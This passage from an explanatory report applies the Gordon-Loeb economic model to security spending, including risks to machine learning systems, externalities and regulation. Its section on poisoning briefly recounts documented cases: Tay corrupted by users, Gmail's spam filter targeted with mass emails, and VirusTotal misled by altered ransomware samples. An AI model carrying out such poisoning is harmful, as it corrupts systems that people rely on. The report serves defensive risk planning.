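The Cyentia Institute estimates that a typical organisation's chance of at least one significant incident in a year rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024. The 2024 figure already combines the chance of an attack with the chance that it succeeds against the security organisations have now, so the ceiling applies to extra spending and not to the whole security budget.

| Cost of an incident | Expected loss per year | Ceiling on extra spending |
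|---|---|---|
| Cyentia mean, $14 million | $1.3 million | $480,000 |
| IBM mean, $4.99 million | $464,000 | $171,000 |
| Cyentia median, $603,000 | $56,000 | $21,000 |

The last row is a mistake because an expected loss has to include rare, very large losses, which barely affect a median. For example, if three companies lose $100,000, $600,000 and $41.3 million, the median loss is $600,000 but the average is $14 million.

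The two means only roughly match the 9.3%. Public records over-represent large losses, so the $1.3 million based on Cyentia's mean may be too high. IBM's mean covers only data breaches, while the 9.3% includes other incidents, such as system failures.

The $14 million figure is also unsuitable for a small company, because the losses of very large companies dominate it. Among companies with annual revenue below $100 million, the Cyentia Institute found a median loss of $357,000, with 5% of losses above $9.1 million. A lognormal distribution fitted to those two figures has a mean of about $2.5 million. At a 9.3% chance per year, the expected annual loss is about $230,000. The spending ceiling is then about $85,000 a year, less than a fifth of the $480,000 implied by the $14 million figure.

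The annual chance of an incident also varies by sector. It is 4.1% in entertainment, 9.1% in healthcare and 11.2% in manufacturing. Maryland Smith Research (2026), from the business school where Gordon and Loeb developed the model, notes that companies can update such figures as they learn more.

Even with the right figures, the ceiling may be too low for a company that a single $9.1 million loss would bankrupt. Such a company has good reason to be risk-averse, and could sensibly spend more on security or buy insurance against the largest losses.

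### Poisoning and model theft

The method is hardest to apply to poisoning and model theft, because nobody knows how often they happen. Vassilev and colleagues list a few documented cases of poisoning. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. MITRE ATLAS records another case, in which someone caused VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, to misclassify ransomware by submitting altered samples of it.

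All three systems kept learning from new data after their release, so these cases are a poor guide to the risk for a model that learns only during scheduled training. They also can't show how often attacks happen, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. The effect of spending is uncertain too, since researchers have tested few defences outside the laboratory. The theft of a very capable model might cause a catastrophic loss, which Gordon and Loeb's economic model explicitly excludes.

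A company can instead calculate how likely an attack would have to be for a defence to pay for itself:

break-even probability = yearly cost of defence ÷ (loss × share of risk removed)

Suppose the hospital could halve its risk of poisoning by spending $20,000 a year on checking its training data, and a poisoned model would cost it $2 million. The checks would break even if the risk without them were 2% a year. The hospital would still have to judge whether its risk was above or below 2%, but would not need an exact estimate.

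### When others bear the harm

The Gordon-Loeb model counts only the company's own losses, so a company that follows it can spend too little once other people's losses are included. Suppose a breach would cost a hospital $1 million and its patients $3 million, and has a 9.3% chance of happening each year. A defence that halves this chance costs $100,000 a year. It would save the hospital an average of $46,500 a year, so the hospital has no financial reason to buy it. But it would also save the patients an average of $139,500 a year, so the total benefit of $186,000 is more than the defence costs.

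Externalities, or costs that fall on other people, are common in machine learning because so many organisations share models and software. A poisoned base model can harm every customer who builds on it, and criminals can use stolen weights against people who have never dealt with the developer.

The study of cyber incidents RAND reported in 2016 found that a typical incident cost about as much as a typical company's yearly information security budget. Its author, Sasha Romanosky, suggested that companies might already be "doing the right thing", which would make government policies to encourage more precautions unnecessary. Companies may be doing the right thing for themselves, but the costs he considered did not include customers' own losses.

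Fines and compensation can make a company pay for more of the harm. If they raised the hospital's own loss from $1 million to $3 million, the defence would save it $139,500 a year and be worth buying. Romanosky preferred insurance discounts for companies that take certain precautions. But an insurer has little reason to offer a discount for preventing harm it would never have to pay for. A legal duty such as the one in Article 15 can require protection even when neither the company nor its insurer would gain from it.
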